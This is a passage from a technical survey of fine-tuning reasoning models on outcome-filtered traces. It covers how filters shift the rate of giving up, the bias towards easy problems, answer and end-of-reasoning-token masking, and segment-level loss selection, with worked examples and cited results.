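With several problems, what the training maximises depends partly on how many traces each problem supplies, because of the factor $1/Z_x$. If the developer makes the same number of attempts at each problem and keeps every success, the number of traces from a problem is proportional to $Z_x$. This cancels the factor, so the first step raises the average pass rate. If the developer instead keeps the same number of traces per problem, the factor remains, and the first step raises the average logarithm of the pass rate, which gives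 more weight to problems the model rarely solves.

After the first step the methods diverge, because reinforcement learning draws new attempts from the changed model while fine-tuning keeps using the old ones. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe the gap with the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Applied to the ratio $p_\theta / p_0$, it gives

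$$Z_x(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta}{p_0}\,v\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[v \log p_\theta] + \text{constant}$$

Fine-tuning on successes maximises the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on the pass rate. The bound is exact before training changes the model and loosens as the model changes further.

One illustration uses two levers. The right lever always gives a reward, and the left one does so half the time. If someone pulls each equally often and keeps only the rewarded pulls, the kept data contain twice as many right pulls as left ones. A policy trained on these data pulls right two thirds of the time and is rewarded 5/6 of the time, up from 3/4. Reinforcement learning would go on to train the policy to pull right every time. Each further round of filtering and training doubles the odds of a right pull, raising its share from 2/3 to 4/5 and then 8/9.

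Qin and Springenberg also propose a correction that needs no new samples. It gives a kept trace more weight the more probable the trace is under the current model relative to the original model. This reaches the best policy in the lever example, but the weights can grow out of control on long texts, so Qin and Springenberg limit them. With traces from the s1 project, the correction raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a 30-problem competition from 56.7% to 66.7%, a difference of three problems. Another model had written those traces, and its probabilities were not available, so Qin and Springenberg substituted those of the model they were training. The result therefore supports using the correction in practice more than it tests the theory. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* analyses a related scheme that weights examples by token probabilities. It finds that the scheme gives a tighter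 bound than ordinary fine-tuning but makes training unstable on some tasks.

The target $p^*$ can be misleading, because it contains only correct outputs and a model that matched it perfectly would never be wrong. On the training problems, a model can approach this by memorising answers. On a new problem, it cannot predict which line of work will succeed, so it can carry over only what tended to accompany success, such as checking a result or trying again after a failure.

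### What the filter does to giving up

In an invented example, a model makes 100 attempts at a hard problem. In 60 of them it gives up early and answers with the result of its first idea, and 3 of those succeed. In the other 40 it persists, and 12 succeed. An outcome filter keeps only the 15 successful attempts, so early give-up falls from 60% of all attempts to 20% of those kept.

On an easy problem the model quits just as often, but quitting succeeds 95% of the time and persisting 97%. The filter keeps 57 attempts that quit and about 39 that persisted, and quits still make up 59%. If $q$ is the share of quits before filtering and $q'$ the share afterwards, both results follow from one formula:

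$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{s_q}{s_p}$$

Here $s_q$ and $s_p$ are the success rates of quitting and persisting. The ratio $s_q/s_p$ is 1/6 on the hard problem and 0.98 on the easy one. An outcome filter therefore makes quitting less common only where quitting lowers the success rate. This is often what a developer wants, because stopping after one good idea on an easy problem saves tokens and is not giving up early. But if a model tends to abandon right answers when it continues, $s_q$ exceeds $s_p$ and the filter makes quitting more common.

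The hard problem contributes far fewer traces to the training set than the easy one. With 100 attempts at each, it supplies 15 of about 111 kept traces, or 14%. Across the whole set, 54% of the traces quit early, only slightly less than the original 60%.

The effect of training on this set depends on whether the model can tell the two problems apart. If it can, it will quit in 20% of its attempts at the hard problem, and its pass rate there will rise from 15% to 25%. If it learns a single quitting rate for both, it will quit in 54% of attempts, and its pass rate on the hard problem will rise only to about 16%. Both projected pass rates assume that persisting will still succeed 30% of the time when the model persists more often. That is optimistic if the attempts that persisted had started better than the ones that quit.

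A second round, under the same assumptions, would cut quits on the hard problem from 20% to 4% of the kept traces and barely change the share on the easy one. STaR's greedy decoding might never achieve this reduction, because it makes only one attempt per problem, following the likeliest tokens, and on the hard problem that attempt probably quits and fails. Yao and colleagues criticize greedy decoding more generally for severely biasing the data across levels of difficulty.

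### Filtering for the behaviour itself

The table compares the outcome filter with a behaviour filter that removes every quit, using the same 200 attempts.

| Rule for keeping an attempt | Kept, hard | Kept, easy | Quits among kept, hard | Quits among kept, easy | Hard problem's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15 | 96 | 20% | 59% | 14% |
| Persisted | 40 | 40 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Correct and persisted | 12 | 39 | 0% | 0% | 24% |
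| Correct, and persisted if the problem is hard | 12 | 96 | 0% | 59% | 11% |

The behaviour filter removes all the quits and balances the two problems, but 28 of the 40 hard traces it keeps end in a wrong answer. This may matter less than it seems, because in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment on Countdown, traces with wrong answers prepared a model for reinforcement learning as well as correct ones did. However, reinforcement learning could then correct that model's answers, and a model that is only fine-tuned has no such later stage.

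The filter also trains the model to persist on the easy problem, where the extra work improves results by two percentage points. Requiring persistence only on hard problems avoids this but leaves an even smaller share of hard traces. Separately, a developer could remove or mask segments of the attempts they keep.

All these figures assume that the filter recognises quitting without error. In practice, another model usually has to read the traces, and it makes mistakes. Suppose a judge misclassifies 18% of the attempts that quit and 18% of those that persisted, about as often as Wang and colleagues' judges passed incorrect thoughts. On the hard problem, it would let through about 11 of the 60 attempts that quit and keep about 33 of the 40 that persisted. Quits would then make up 25% of the kept traces, more than the 20% that a simple answer check leaves. The judge would leave a smaller share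 of quits than the answer check only if its error rate were below about 14%.

Using both filters is much more robust. With the same 18% error rate, only 5% of the hard-problem traces that are both correct and labelled as persistent would be quits, because a quit is kept only if the judge mislabels it and its answer is correct. On the easy problem, the answer check helps very little, and about a quarter of the kept traces would still be quits.

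This calculation treats the judge's errors as random. A judge that looks for phrases such as "this would take too long" will miss traces where the model stops without comment, and training on the remaining traces could then teach the model to quit silently. More generally, the trained model can learn traits that the filter does not detect.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

The three traces that quit on the hard problem but still gave the right answer are lucky guesses, or close to it. Outcome filters keep such traces in other settings too. Zelikman and colleagues point out that on CommonsenseQA, random guessing is right 20% of the time and simple word-matching about 30%.

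How much this contaminates the data depends on difficulty. Suppose a model reasons soundly with probability $r$ and is then always right, and otherwise guesses and is right with probability $c$. The share of correct answers that come from guessing is

$$\frac{(1-r)\,c}{r + (1-r)\,c}$$

With five options, a guess is right with probability $c = 0.2$. If the model reasons soundly through a question 80% of the time, about 5% of the kept traces are guesses. If it does so only 10% of the time, 64% are. Hard problems supply the traces in which persistence matters most, but also have the largest share of kept traces in which the reasoning contributed nothing. This share is smaller for problems with open-ended answers, because a guess is rarely right.

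Koh and colleagues measured this effect by having GPT-4o grade samples of 100 kept traces from two versions of STaR, one of which favoured neglected and difficult problems. Across four datasets, that version produced on average 9% more correct answers with flawed reasoning. When Zelikman and colleagues made sampling more random to get more correct answers, more of those answers also came from wrong reasoning, and on arithmetic the model's working degenerated into meaningless text.

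Filtering can still improve the reasoning even when the filter checks only the answer. Zelikman and colleagues showed 20 crowdworkers explanations for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the earlier one. Good reasoning leads to right answers more often than bad reasoning, so an answer check selects for it on average, just as it selects for persistence on hard problems.

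Checking the steps as well as the answer helps filter out traces that reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Yuan and colleagues check every calculation, which takes little computation and works for arithmetic. For other subjects, a developer can train a model to score each step, but Koh and colleagues note that this needs much more labelling and computation.

### Correcting the lean towards easy problems

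In a real training run, the imbalance can be larger than in the example. Koh and colleagues found that over ten rounds on a set of school science problems, STaR trained on the hard questions once or twice and the easy ones 10 to 13 times. The imbalance persisted as the model improved. Averaged over six datasets, 72% of the questions in the least-used quarter and 91% of those in the most-used quarter were still in the same quarter three rounds later.

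The simplest remedy is to limit how many traces each problem contributes. If the two invented problems each supplied 15 traces, quits would make up 40% of the set instead of 54%. The limit discards most of the easy successes but needs no extra sampling. Raising the hard problem's contribution to 96 traces instead would require sampling it more than six times as often.

Yao and colleagues sample some problems more than others. They first make trial attempts to estimate each problem's pass rate $p_x$ and the typical size $G_x$ of the gradient from its correct traces. In the simplest form of their rule, the number of attempts is then proportional to $G_x / \sqrt{p_x}$. If both invented problems had the same $G_x$, the hard one would get 143 of the 200 attempts, and its share of the kept traces would double to 28%. A further term reduces the number of attempts at problems the model almost never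 solves, where more attempts would probably be wasted.

This rule is meant to make the gradient less noisy, and its derivation already gives each problem equal weight. With the rule, training needed a quarter to half as many updates to reach the same accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model also finished higher, averaging 39.6% over five mathematics benchmarks compared with 36.4% without it, but a 7-billion-parameter model ended at about 49% either way.

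Koh and colleagues' method, AdaSTaR, changes the order in which the model attempts problems, starting with those it has gone longest without trying. Ties go to the problems with the lowest recent pass rate. To limit flawed traces, AdaSTaR also repeats easier problems while the model is weak and phases this out as training accuracy rises. It matched or beat the accuracy of ten other methods on all six benchmarks and used an average of 59% less computation than the most accurate of them.

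Koh and colleagues also tested the method without the extra easy problems. Average accuracy fell to 68.3%, below the 75.9% of the version of STaR it builds on. Nearly all of that gap comes from one benchmark of causal reasoning, where accuracy dropped from 94.2% to 52.4%. On the other five, the average fell by less than a point. Koh and colleagues conclude that favouring hard problems backfires unless something limits it, but these results are weak evidence that it does so in general.

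Song and colleagues' rule of dropping tasks that the model always or never solves is cruder, but it works in the same direction. With ten attempts per problem, the model would solve 65% of easy problems like the invented one every time, and the rule would drop them. In a large set split equally between easy and hard problems, the hard ones would then supply about a third of the kept traces instead of 14%. The rule is less reliable with only three attempts, because it would drop the 61% of hard problems on which every attempt failed, even though the model can solve them.

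Song and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model solved less than 10% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, before training on the filtered traces and 57.8% after. Most of that gain presumably comes from the stronger models that wrote the traces. Those models' pass rates also determined which tasks counted as difficult, but a task that is easy for them may be hard for the model being trained.

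None of these remedies helps when every attempt at a problem fails, even if the model fails only because it always gives up. A developer could adapt STaR's hint by replacing the answer with a note like the one about partial credit in the pre-commit-hook experiment, then keep the attempts that persist and delete the note before training. The note would not give the model an answer to reason backwards from. But none of the runs that began repairs under the experiment's note finished them, so an outcome filter would have discarded them all.

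## What changes when the final answer is left out of the loss?

A filter selects whole traces, and a loss mask then determines which of their tokens the model learns to predict. Answer masking keeps the reasoning trace in the loss and leaves out the final answer. It seems a natural choice for making a reasoning model give up less often, because the model continues or gives up during its reasoning, before it writes the answer. Its effect depends mainly on how long the answer is compared with the trace, and on whether the mask also covers the end-of-reasoning token.

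### The masked loss and four masks

Training usually minimises the average loss over the tokens that count. In the form that *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives, this is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(u_t \mid u_{<t})}{\sum_{t} m_t}$$

where $u$ is the whole text and $m_t$ is one for a token that counts and zero for a masked one. Because of the denominator, masking some tokens gives the others more weight. Suppose a trace has 4,000 tokens and its answer has 40. If everything counts, each token has a weight of 1/4,040. Masking the answer changes that to 1/4,000, which is almost the same. Masking the trace instead gives each answer token a weight of 1/40, about 100 times as much as before.

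Developers also average the loss in different ways. *Muted Distillation* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) averages over all the unmasked tokens in a batch, so a 4,000-token trace counts 20 times as much as a 200-token one. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (Ghita and Desai, 2026) averages within each text first, so both traces count equally. Averaging over the batch probably suits training for persistence better, because long traces are more likely to contain a failure and a recovery.

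Four masks cover most of what developers do.

| Mask | Tokens that count | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Trace and answer | The working and the answer that follows it |
| Trace only (answer masking) | Trace, with or without the end-of-reasoning token | The working |
| Answer only | Answer | The answer, with the trace as context |
| Empty reasoning block excluded | Answer, in data that has no traces | The answer, without learning to skip the reasoning |

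Developers ordinarily train a reasoning model on both the trace and the final answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model whose developers compute the loss on the last reply in a conversation and its trace, and use earlier turns only as context.

The last mask in the table is for datasets that contain only questions and answers. For these, some chat templates insert an empty reasoning block, which is an opening marker followed immediately by an end-of-reasoning token. A model trained on this block learns to stop reasoning as soon as it starts, so the mask excludes the block from the loss.

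### What answer masking removes

A masked token affects the loss only as context for later tokens. In a single exchange, nothing comes after the final answer, so masking the answer is the same as deleting it and training on a text that ends with the trace. Masking the trace is different because, as *EKLAV* (2026) points out, the answer tokens still attend to the masked reasoning, so the answer's loss can send a gradient back through those positions.

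When the final answer is left out of the loss, it still affects which traces the model trains on, because an outcome filter has already used it to decide which ones to keep.

The trace also tends to contain the answer. In the Countdown example, the model reached the target before it closed the trace, so the final answer only restates the result. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied when a model settles on its answer. Their model, Qwen3-8B, reasoned about whether to speak up in a group conversation, and they trained simple classifiers to predict its decision from its internal activations. Three quarters of the way through the trace, the classifiers did little better than ones that saw only the conversation. At the end of the trace they scored 0.976, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training on the whole trace therefore covers the part in which the model reaches its decision.

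Masking the final answer also doesn't prevent training from changing how the model writes answers. The same parameters produce every token, so an update that makes a phrase more likely in the trace can change the answer too. Zhang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the immediate effect can be small. In their experiments, the gradient from the trace was nearly at right angles to the gradient from the text after it, which means that a small training step on one hardly changes the loss on the other. The effect can be substantial over a full training run. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) had models give an answer first and justify it afterwards, and computed the training loss only on the justifications. In 73% of model-benchmark pairs, the trained models answered more accurately than the same models did when only prompted to work this way.

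### The end-of-reasoning token

The end-of-reasoning token sits between the trace and the answer, so a developer who leaves the answer out of the loss has to decide whether to leave out this token too. It is one token among thousands, but it is the only one from which the model learns when to stop reasoning.

Suppose 100 of a model's own attempts reach a point where it gives this token a probability of 0.2. The model stops in 20 of them and continues in 80. Training raises the token's score in proportion to 0.8 (1 − 0.2) for each attempt that stops, and lowers it in proportion to 0.2 for each attempt that continues. The increases total 16 (20 × 0.8) and so do the decreases (80 × 0.2), so training on all the attempts leaves the probability unchanged.

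A filter that drops 15 of the 20 attempts that stopped changes this balance, because the upward total falls to 4 while the downward total stays at 16. The probability of stopping at that point then falls until it reaches 5/85, or about 6%. If the developer also masks the end-of-reasoning token, the upward total is zero, because the five good stops no longer count. Every remaining example then trains the model to continue, and with enough training the probability of stopping falls towards zero. Masking this token therefore discourages the model from stopping after the work is done as much as it discourages giving up.

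Ghita and Desai saw this kind of failure when they trained a small model to match a larger model's probabilities at each position, comparing only the larger model's most likely tokens. In early runs, the comparison could omit the end-of-reasoning token, and the trained models often failed to close their traces. Including the trace's opening and closing markers in the comparison at every position made this less common but did not eliminate it. With another model family, comparing 131 tokens per position worked well, but with 26 or fewer the trained model did not emit the end-of-reasoning token.

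A model can also learn when to stop from where the stopping token appears in its training text. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, the model writes an answer and then a critique of it. If the critique confirms the answer, the training text ends there with a token that closes the whole output, but if the critique finds an error, the text continues with a revision.

That closing token comes after the final answer, so an answer mask that runs to the end of the text covers it too. The model must then rely on earlier training to end its reply at the right point. Twist and colleagues show that fine-tuning can disrupt this ability. After they trained Olmo-3-7B on chemistry answers without traces, it left its reasoning unfinished in 55% of responses on school mathematics. Fewer than 1% of responses hit the length limit. In nearly all the other unfinished responses, the model ended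 its output in the middle of the trace.

### How much of the loss the answer carries

If every token has the same loss, the answer's share of the total is its share of the tokens. A 40-token answer after a 4,000-token trace makes up 1% of the loss, so masking it leaves the other 99% unchanged. A 600-token answer, such as a short program or a written-up proof, makes up 13% after the same trace and 75% after a 200-token trace.

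In practice, the loss differs from token to token. If answer tokens have an average loss of $\ell_a$ and trace tokens an average loss of $\ell_r$, the answer's share is

$$\frac{n_a \ell_a}{n_a \ell_a + n_r \ell_r}$$

where $n_a$ and $n_r$ are the two lengths. An answer that copies its result from the trace is easy to predict. If its tokens average 0.05 and the trace's average 0.5, the 600-token answer falls from 13% of the loss to 1.5% after the long trace, and from 75% to 23% after the short one.

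Zhang and colleagues measured the imbalance in agents that answer questions about documents. The trace held 79% of the tokens in each response, 3.8 times as many as the rest of the response. Its gradient was typically 5.5 times as large as the gradient from the rest, so the trace dominated training even more than its length would suggest.

For long traces that the model wrote itself, then, answer masking probably changes little. It can matter more when traces are short, when answers are long, or when someone else wrote the answers in a style that the model finds hard to predict. It also matters more when the developer has deliberately given the answer extra weight. Ghita and Desai do this by averaging the loss over the trace and over the answer separately and then combining the two averages:

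$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\bar{L}_{\text{trace}} + \lambda\,\bar{L}_{\text{answer}}$$

Setting $\lambda$, the answer's share of the loss, to zero masks the answer, and setting it to one trains the model only on the answer. The paper uses 0.5, so the 40-token answer counts for half the loss instead of 1%.

### The case for masking, and the case against

One reason Sin and colleagues mask the answer is to keep the model from overfitting to it. The risk is greatest when a developer repeats a small dataset many times, as Ren and colleagues did. But the trace is repeated too, so if it states the answer, the model can still memorise the answer from there.

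Masking is more clearly useful alongside a behaviour filter. In the earlier invented example, 28 of the 40 persistent traces on the hard problem ended in wrong answers. Answer masking lets the developer use those traces without training the model to give the 28 wrong answers to users. But anything wrong in the trace itself, such as a mistaken result or a bad intention, still counts in the loss.

Masking the final answer puts all the training pressure on the reasoning, but when traces are long, the reasoning already receives almost all of it. Masking also helps when the answers come from another model, because the student does not learn to imitate that model's presentation.

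The drawback is that the developer loses control over the answer, which is the part the user reads. Training on the trace can change the format of answers, and there is no loss on the answer to correct this. For the same reason, the answer may come to depend less on the trace. For example, a model may learn to write traces that try several approaches without learning to base its answer on the one that worked.

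Some developers have instead given answers more weight. Ghita and Desai report from a companion study that balancing the average loss on the reasoning against the average loss on the answer gave better results than counting every token equally. This only modestly supports training on answers, because all the students they trained on reasoning traces scored below the untrained model on their main benchmark, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

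Agents raise a further difficulty because much of their persistence happens outside the trace, when they run another command or edit another file instead of giving up. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model Agents*, divide an agent's record into reasoning, actions and observations (the text its tools return). They mask the observations and give reasoning and actions separate losses, arguing that a single loss favours the many reasoning tokens over the few that carry out an action. On three benchmarks, their agents did better than agents trained with a single loss, but the method also orders the examples by complexity, so the gain may not come from the separate losses alone.

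A trace-only mask would go much further than that single loss and drop all the actions. In the pre-commit-hook experiment, it would leave nothing to train on, because Qwen-3-Coder-30B writes no trace.

### Direct tests of training on the trace alone

Few experiments have tested answer masking directly, and none of those described here uses it in ordinary fine-tuning on filtered traces. The closest, by Zhang and colleagues, uses on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own text and a stronger teacher model scores every token, so there is no filter and the student also learns from its failures. The student was Qwen3.5-4B, and the teacher was from the same family and had about 100 times as many parameters.

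Three versions of the student were trained, one with the loss on everything, one with the loss on only the trace, and one with the loss on only the text after the trace, which includes the agent's commands. One benchmark consists of questions about a large archive of US Treasury documents, and the other consists of requests for changes to spreadsheets.

| Tokens in the loss | Document questions solved | Spreadsheet tasks solved |
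|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 13.2% | 30.9% |
| Everything | 35.0% | 55.5% |
| Trace only | 30.9% | 57.9% |
| Text after the trace only | 32.0% | 55.5% |

Training on the trace alone produced most of the improvement on the document questions and slightly more than the full improvement on the spreadsheets. The student got much better at choosing commands without being trained on them directly, presumably because better reasoning led to better commands. The differences between the three masks are too small and inconsistent to rank them based on 133 document questions and 400 spreadsheet tasks.

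Both partial masks also shortened the student's outputs. On the document questions, the student used about 27,000 tokens per task with either mask, compared with 36,000 when trained on everything. Zhang and colleagues found that a teacher that reads the student's unfinished reasoning tends to extend it with words such as "wait" and "hmm", and the student learns to do the same. With their own method, which hides the trace from the teacher and trains only on the text after it, the student used 15,600 tokens and solved 37.7% of the document questions. Ordinary fine-tuning has no teacher to score the tokens, so this advantage probably doesn't carry over.

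Sin and colleagues also left the answer out of the loss, and their models improved on plain direct answering in 91% of the settings they evaluated. This is only weak evidence about answer masking in reasoning models, because their models answer before they reason. A loss on the answer can then only teach the model to guess better, since it hasn't worked anything out yet. When the answer follows a trace, the loss can also teach the model to use that trace.

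### Masks that do the reverse

Most published masks keep the answer and drop the reasoning. Some developers do this to shorten the output. *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, removes part or all of the trace so that the student learns to reach the solution without writing out the reasoning. Others do it to train a model on new answers without damaging its reasoning.

Mendi and Bent tried the second of these uses on data that resemble filtered traces. From traces written by Qwen3-8B, they kept only those that ended in a correct decision about whether to speak, then trained the same model on the decision alone. It still wrote a trace in about 99% of cases. When the model was instead trained on decisions with no trace in the context, it did well answering directly but poorly when it reasoned first. Its macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights speaking and silence equally, was then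 0.367, compared with 0.536 for the untrained model reasoning first.

Keeping the traces as context preserved the reasoning, but the score still fell as more of the training examples called for speaking. In Mendi and Bent's test data, speaking was the right choice about 13% of the time. They trained three versions, with speaking called for in 13%, 38% and 50% of the examples, and these scored 0.455, 0.372 and 0.357 respectively.

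Mendi and Bent attribute the decline to the mismatch between the two shares, which made the model speak too readily. The model ranked moments for speaking about as well after the most mismatched version of training as it had before training. That fits their explanation, but the version with no mismatch also produced a drop, nearly half as large as the largest one. Some of this may be chance, since only a few dozen of the 400 test cases called for speaking.

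The loss may be another reason. After a trace that leads to a decision, the decision itself is usually close to certain, so the model learns little from predicting it. Yet when everything else is masked, that one token receives the full weight of the example. Answer masking would remove this problem but not the mismatch, because traces that favor speaking would still be too common in the training set.

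A mask also can't recover reasoning that the text doesn't contain. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 answers arithmetic problems better after writing meaningless filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. Training Qwen3-235B on these outputs taught it to write the filler but not to benefit from it. The result was the same whether the loss covered the whole output or only the answer.

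Twist and colleagues tested the mask that excludes an empty reasoning block from the loss. They fine-tuned four reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions with answers but no traces, and measured how often each model still wrote a valid trace (complete and not empty). The table shows these rates before training, after training with the empty block in the loss, and after training with it masked.

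| Model | Chemistry: before | Block trained | Block masked | School maths: before | Block trained | Block masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 0% | 81% | 98% | 60% | 100% |
| Nemotron-7B | 73% | 0% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 57% | 71% | 62% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 84% | 62% | 62% | 100% | 80% | 69% |

For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, masking the block raised the share of responses with valid chemistry traces from zero to at least three quarters. The block contains only a few tokens, so a token's share of the loss can be a poor guide to its influence. One of these tokens is the end-of-reasoning token, placed where it means that the model should not reason at all, and every training text contains this example.

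The mask did not help the other two models. Llama-R1-8B lost its chemistry traces when trained in its default format, which has no reasoning block, but including an empty block prevented this even without a mask. Olmo-3-7B did slightly worse on school mathematics with the block masked, and its rate fell to 53% when Twist and colleagues also masked the prompt.

Preserving the traces also lowered accuracy on the chemistry questions. Qwen3-8B answered 54% correctly when it had learned to skip its reasoning, and 43% with the block masked. Part of the gap comes from traces that the masked version never finished. All of these masks keep the answer in the loss, so they show how to protect reasoning while training on answers but don't test what happens when the answer is left out.

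### Traces or solutions before reinforcement learning

A different comparison removes the trace from the training text. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 43,500 mathematics problems. One version learned from reasoning traces that led to correct answers, and the other from the final solutions alone. Both then went through reinforcement learning under poor conditions. One condition had only eight problems, another had wrong reference answers for 70% of the problems, and a third based the reward on agreement among the model's own attempts.

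The version trained on solutions alone did not improve, or got worse, in all three conditions. The version trained on traces improved modestly with eight problems and with rewards for agreement, but not with the wrong reference answers. When Rahman and colleagues first trained the model on 52 billion tokens of additional mathematical text, training on traces led to much larger gains in all three conditions. Training on solutions after the same extra text led to only modest gains, and only with the wrong reference answers.

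A language model also judged whether each trace justified its answer, and training on traces raised the share of traces that did. This result is relevant to the worry that a model's traces might stop supporting its answers, since a model trained only on answers can learn to produce them without supporting reasoning. An instruction-tuned Llama model without this additional training did so during reinforcement learning on eight problems. It quickly reached a perfect score, but many of its correct answers did not follow from its reasoning.

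This result, like Ren and colleagues' finding that solutions without traces barely helped on a hard competition, suggests that most of what a model learns from such data comes from the traces. A developer could therefore plausibly leave the answer out without the model learning much less. But the two versions differed only in whether the training text included the reasoning, and the solution counted in the loss for both. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model trains without traces, but it doesn't test whether the traces would have worked as well without the solutions.

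## Which parts of a successful trace should be trained on?

Traces that pass an outcome filter end in the right answer, but not every part of them helped to reach it. Suppose a model writes a 4,000-token trace. The first 300 tokens restate the problem, and the next 1,300 follow an approach that fails. Over the following 100 tokens, the model notices the failure and picks another approach, which produces the answer 900 tokens later. The last 1,400 tokens repeatedly check the same result. Ordinary fine-tuning weights all 4,000 tokens equally, so it teaches the failed approach and the repeated checks along with the recovery.

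A developer can delete the unwanted parts of a successful trace, or keep them as context and mask them out of the loss. Both options need a rule to identify those parts, and a rule based only on waste can easily exclude the steps where the model recovers from a mistake.

### Measuring influence on the answer

An obvious way to test a passage is to delete it and see whether the model still gives the right answer. But deletion often changes nothing, because later text repeats what the passage established. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, instead use integrated gradients, a method for dividing the credit for a model's output among its inputs. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers $x$. The method starts from a neutral list $x'$, typically that of a padding token, and moves gradually from $x'$ to $x$. Along the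 way it records how strongly each number affects $F$, the model's prediction of the correct answer:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A token's attribution $a$ is the sum of these values over its whole list. It is positive if the token made the correct answer more likely and negative if the token made that answer less likely. Wang, Liu and Ren turn the attributions into a loss mask in four steps.

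1. Split the trace into segments at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".
2. For each segment of $N$ tokens, compute

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\sum |a_n|}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{\left|\sum a_n\right|}{\sum |a_n|}$$

3. Rank the segments by strength and select from the top until the selection holds 70% of the trace's total strength.
4. Remove any selected segment whose consistency is above 0.8. Train on the rest of the selection and mask everything else.

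A segment of four tokens with attributions of 0.3, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.1 has a strength of 0.4 and a consistency of 0.25. A segment of four tokens with attributions of 0.2 each has the same strength but a consistency of 1, so step 4 removes it. The rationale is that segments whose attributions share a sign tend to restate a known answer or pursue a badly mistaken idea, while segments with mixed signs tend to contain exploration and correction. The final selection includes about a third of the segments and 45% of the tokens.

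In training on 817 mathematics problems, masking the low-ranked segments raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average over six benchmarks to 46.9%, from 44.8% with full traces, and made its responses 18% shorter. Those scores come from one deterministic attempt per problem and are noisy, with one small benchmark rising by 13 points and another falling by 10. With repeated sampling, the gain shrank to 0.8 points (from 50.9% to 51.7%), and a 7-billion-parameter model gained only 0.3. Masking random segments left the smaller model at 50.8%, so choosing segments by attribution does seem to help a little. Deleting the low-ranked segments instead of masking them lowered its score to 49.2%, probably because the deletions left gaps in the reasoning.

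The method does not account for the model recovering from mistakes. Because strength uses absolute values, a wrong approach can rank highly if it influenced the answer, and the model then trains on the mistake. If a word such as "Wait" belongs to the segment it opens, masking that segment also removes the model's decision to reconsider.

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VCORE*, use graded weights instead of ones and zeros. They take a small training step on other examples and measure how much each token's loss falls. This estimates $s_t$, the token's usefulness for reducing the loss in general, and the token's weight is then

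$$q_t = \frac{e^{\tau s_t}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}$$

where a larger $\tau$ concentrates training on fewer tokens. In the 32-billion-parameter model they tested, average accuracy on mathematics and programming rose from 36.0% with equal weights to 41.3%. On other subjects it rose from 43.8% to 45.9%, but a simpler scheme that multiplies each token's loss by the model's own probability for it reached 49.6%. That simpler scheme looks like a bad choice for teaching persistence. If a model gives a 5% probability to trying again after a failure, the token that begins the new attempt gets a twentieth of the weight of a token the model was sure of.

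### Cutting by position

Choosing what to train on by position takes much less computation, since it requires no scoring. In *Distilling the Essence*, Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) kept only the first half of each training text, counting the prompt, trace and answer together. Their student models were trained to predict the tokens of existing traces and to match the probabilities that a larger teacher model gave at each position. Across 30 combinations of models, datasets and benchmarks, students trained on the first half kept an average of 91% of the accuracy that full texts gave (ranging from 75% to 99%), with about half the computation. Students trained on the second half did much worse.

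Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues conclude that the useful reasoning comes early. In a sample of texts, the first derivation of the correct answer came near the midpoint, and most of what followed was verification and restatement. But their comparison between training on the first half and training on the second is unfair, because they removed the unused half completely. The second-half training data therefore contained the end of a solution without the question or the work that led to it. Keeping the first half as context and masking its loss would show whether training on late tokens is less useful. The same experiments did mask the loss on whole sections in this way, and masking the answer made little difference to accuracy.

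Cutting a text in half also removes the end-of-reasoning token if the midpoint falls inside the trace, which it usually does. In ordinary fine-tuning, this would have the same drawback as masking that token.

In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) found that the end of a trace does matter, provided the beginning is also included. They compared training on full traces with training on only the beginning, only the end, and both ends without the middle. The table gives average accuracy over two mathematics benchmarks and one of graduate-level science. The s1 set has 1,000 examples, and the sample from OpenThoughts, a larger collection, has 100,000.

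| Model and traces | Full | Beginning | End | Both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, s1 | 73.5% | 73.7% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, s1 | 63.9% | 61.0% | 57.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, OpenThoughts | 65.8% | 62.2% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, OpenThoughts | 59.0% | 58.2% | 52.7% | 60.0% |

Training on the beginning and end of a trace beat training on the full trace every time, but by less than two points, and most of the 32-billion-parameter model's gain comes from a single competition with 30 problems. It is safer to conclude only that leaving out the middle didn't hurt performance.

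Hwang and colleagues explain this by saying that the middle of a trace is redundant. When they removed part of a finished trace and had a model write the answer again, removing the middle changed the answer least. However, the end of a trace usually states the result, so a model that can read the end hardly needs the middle to write the answer. When it solves a new problem, it has to work out the result itself.

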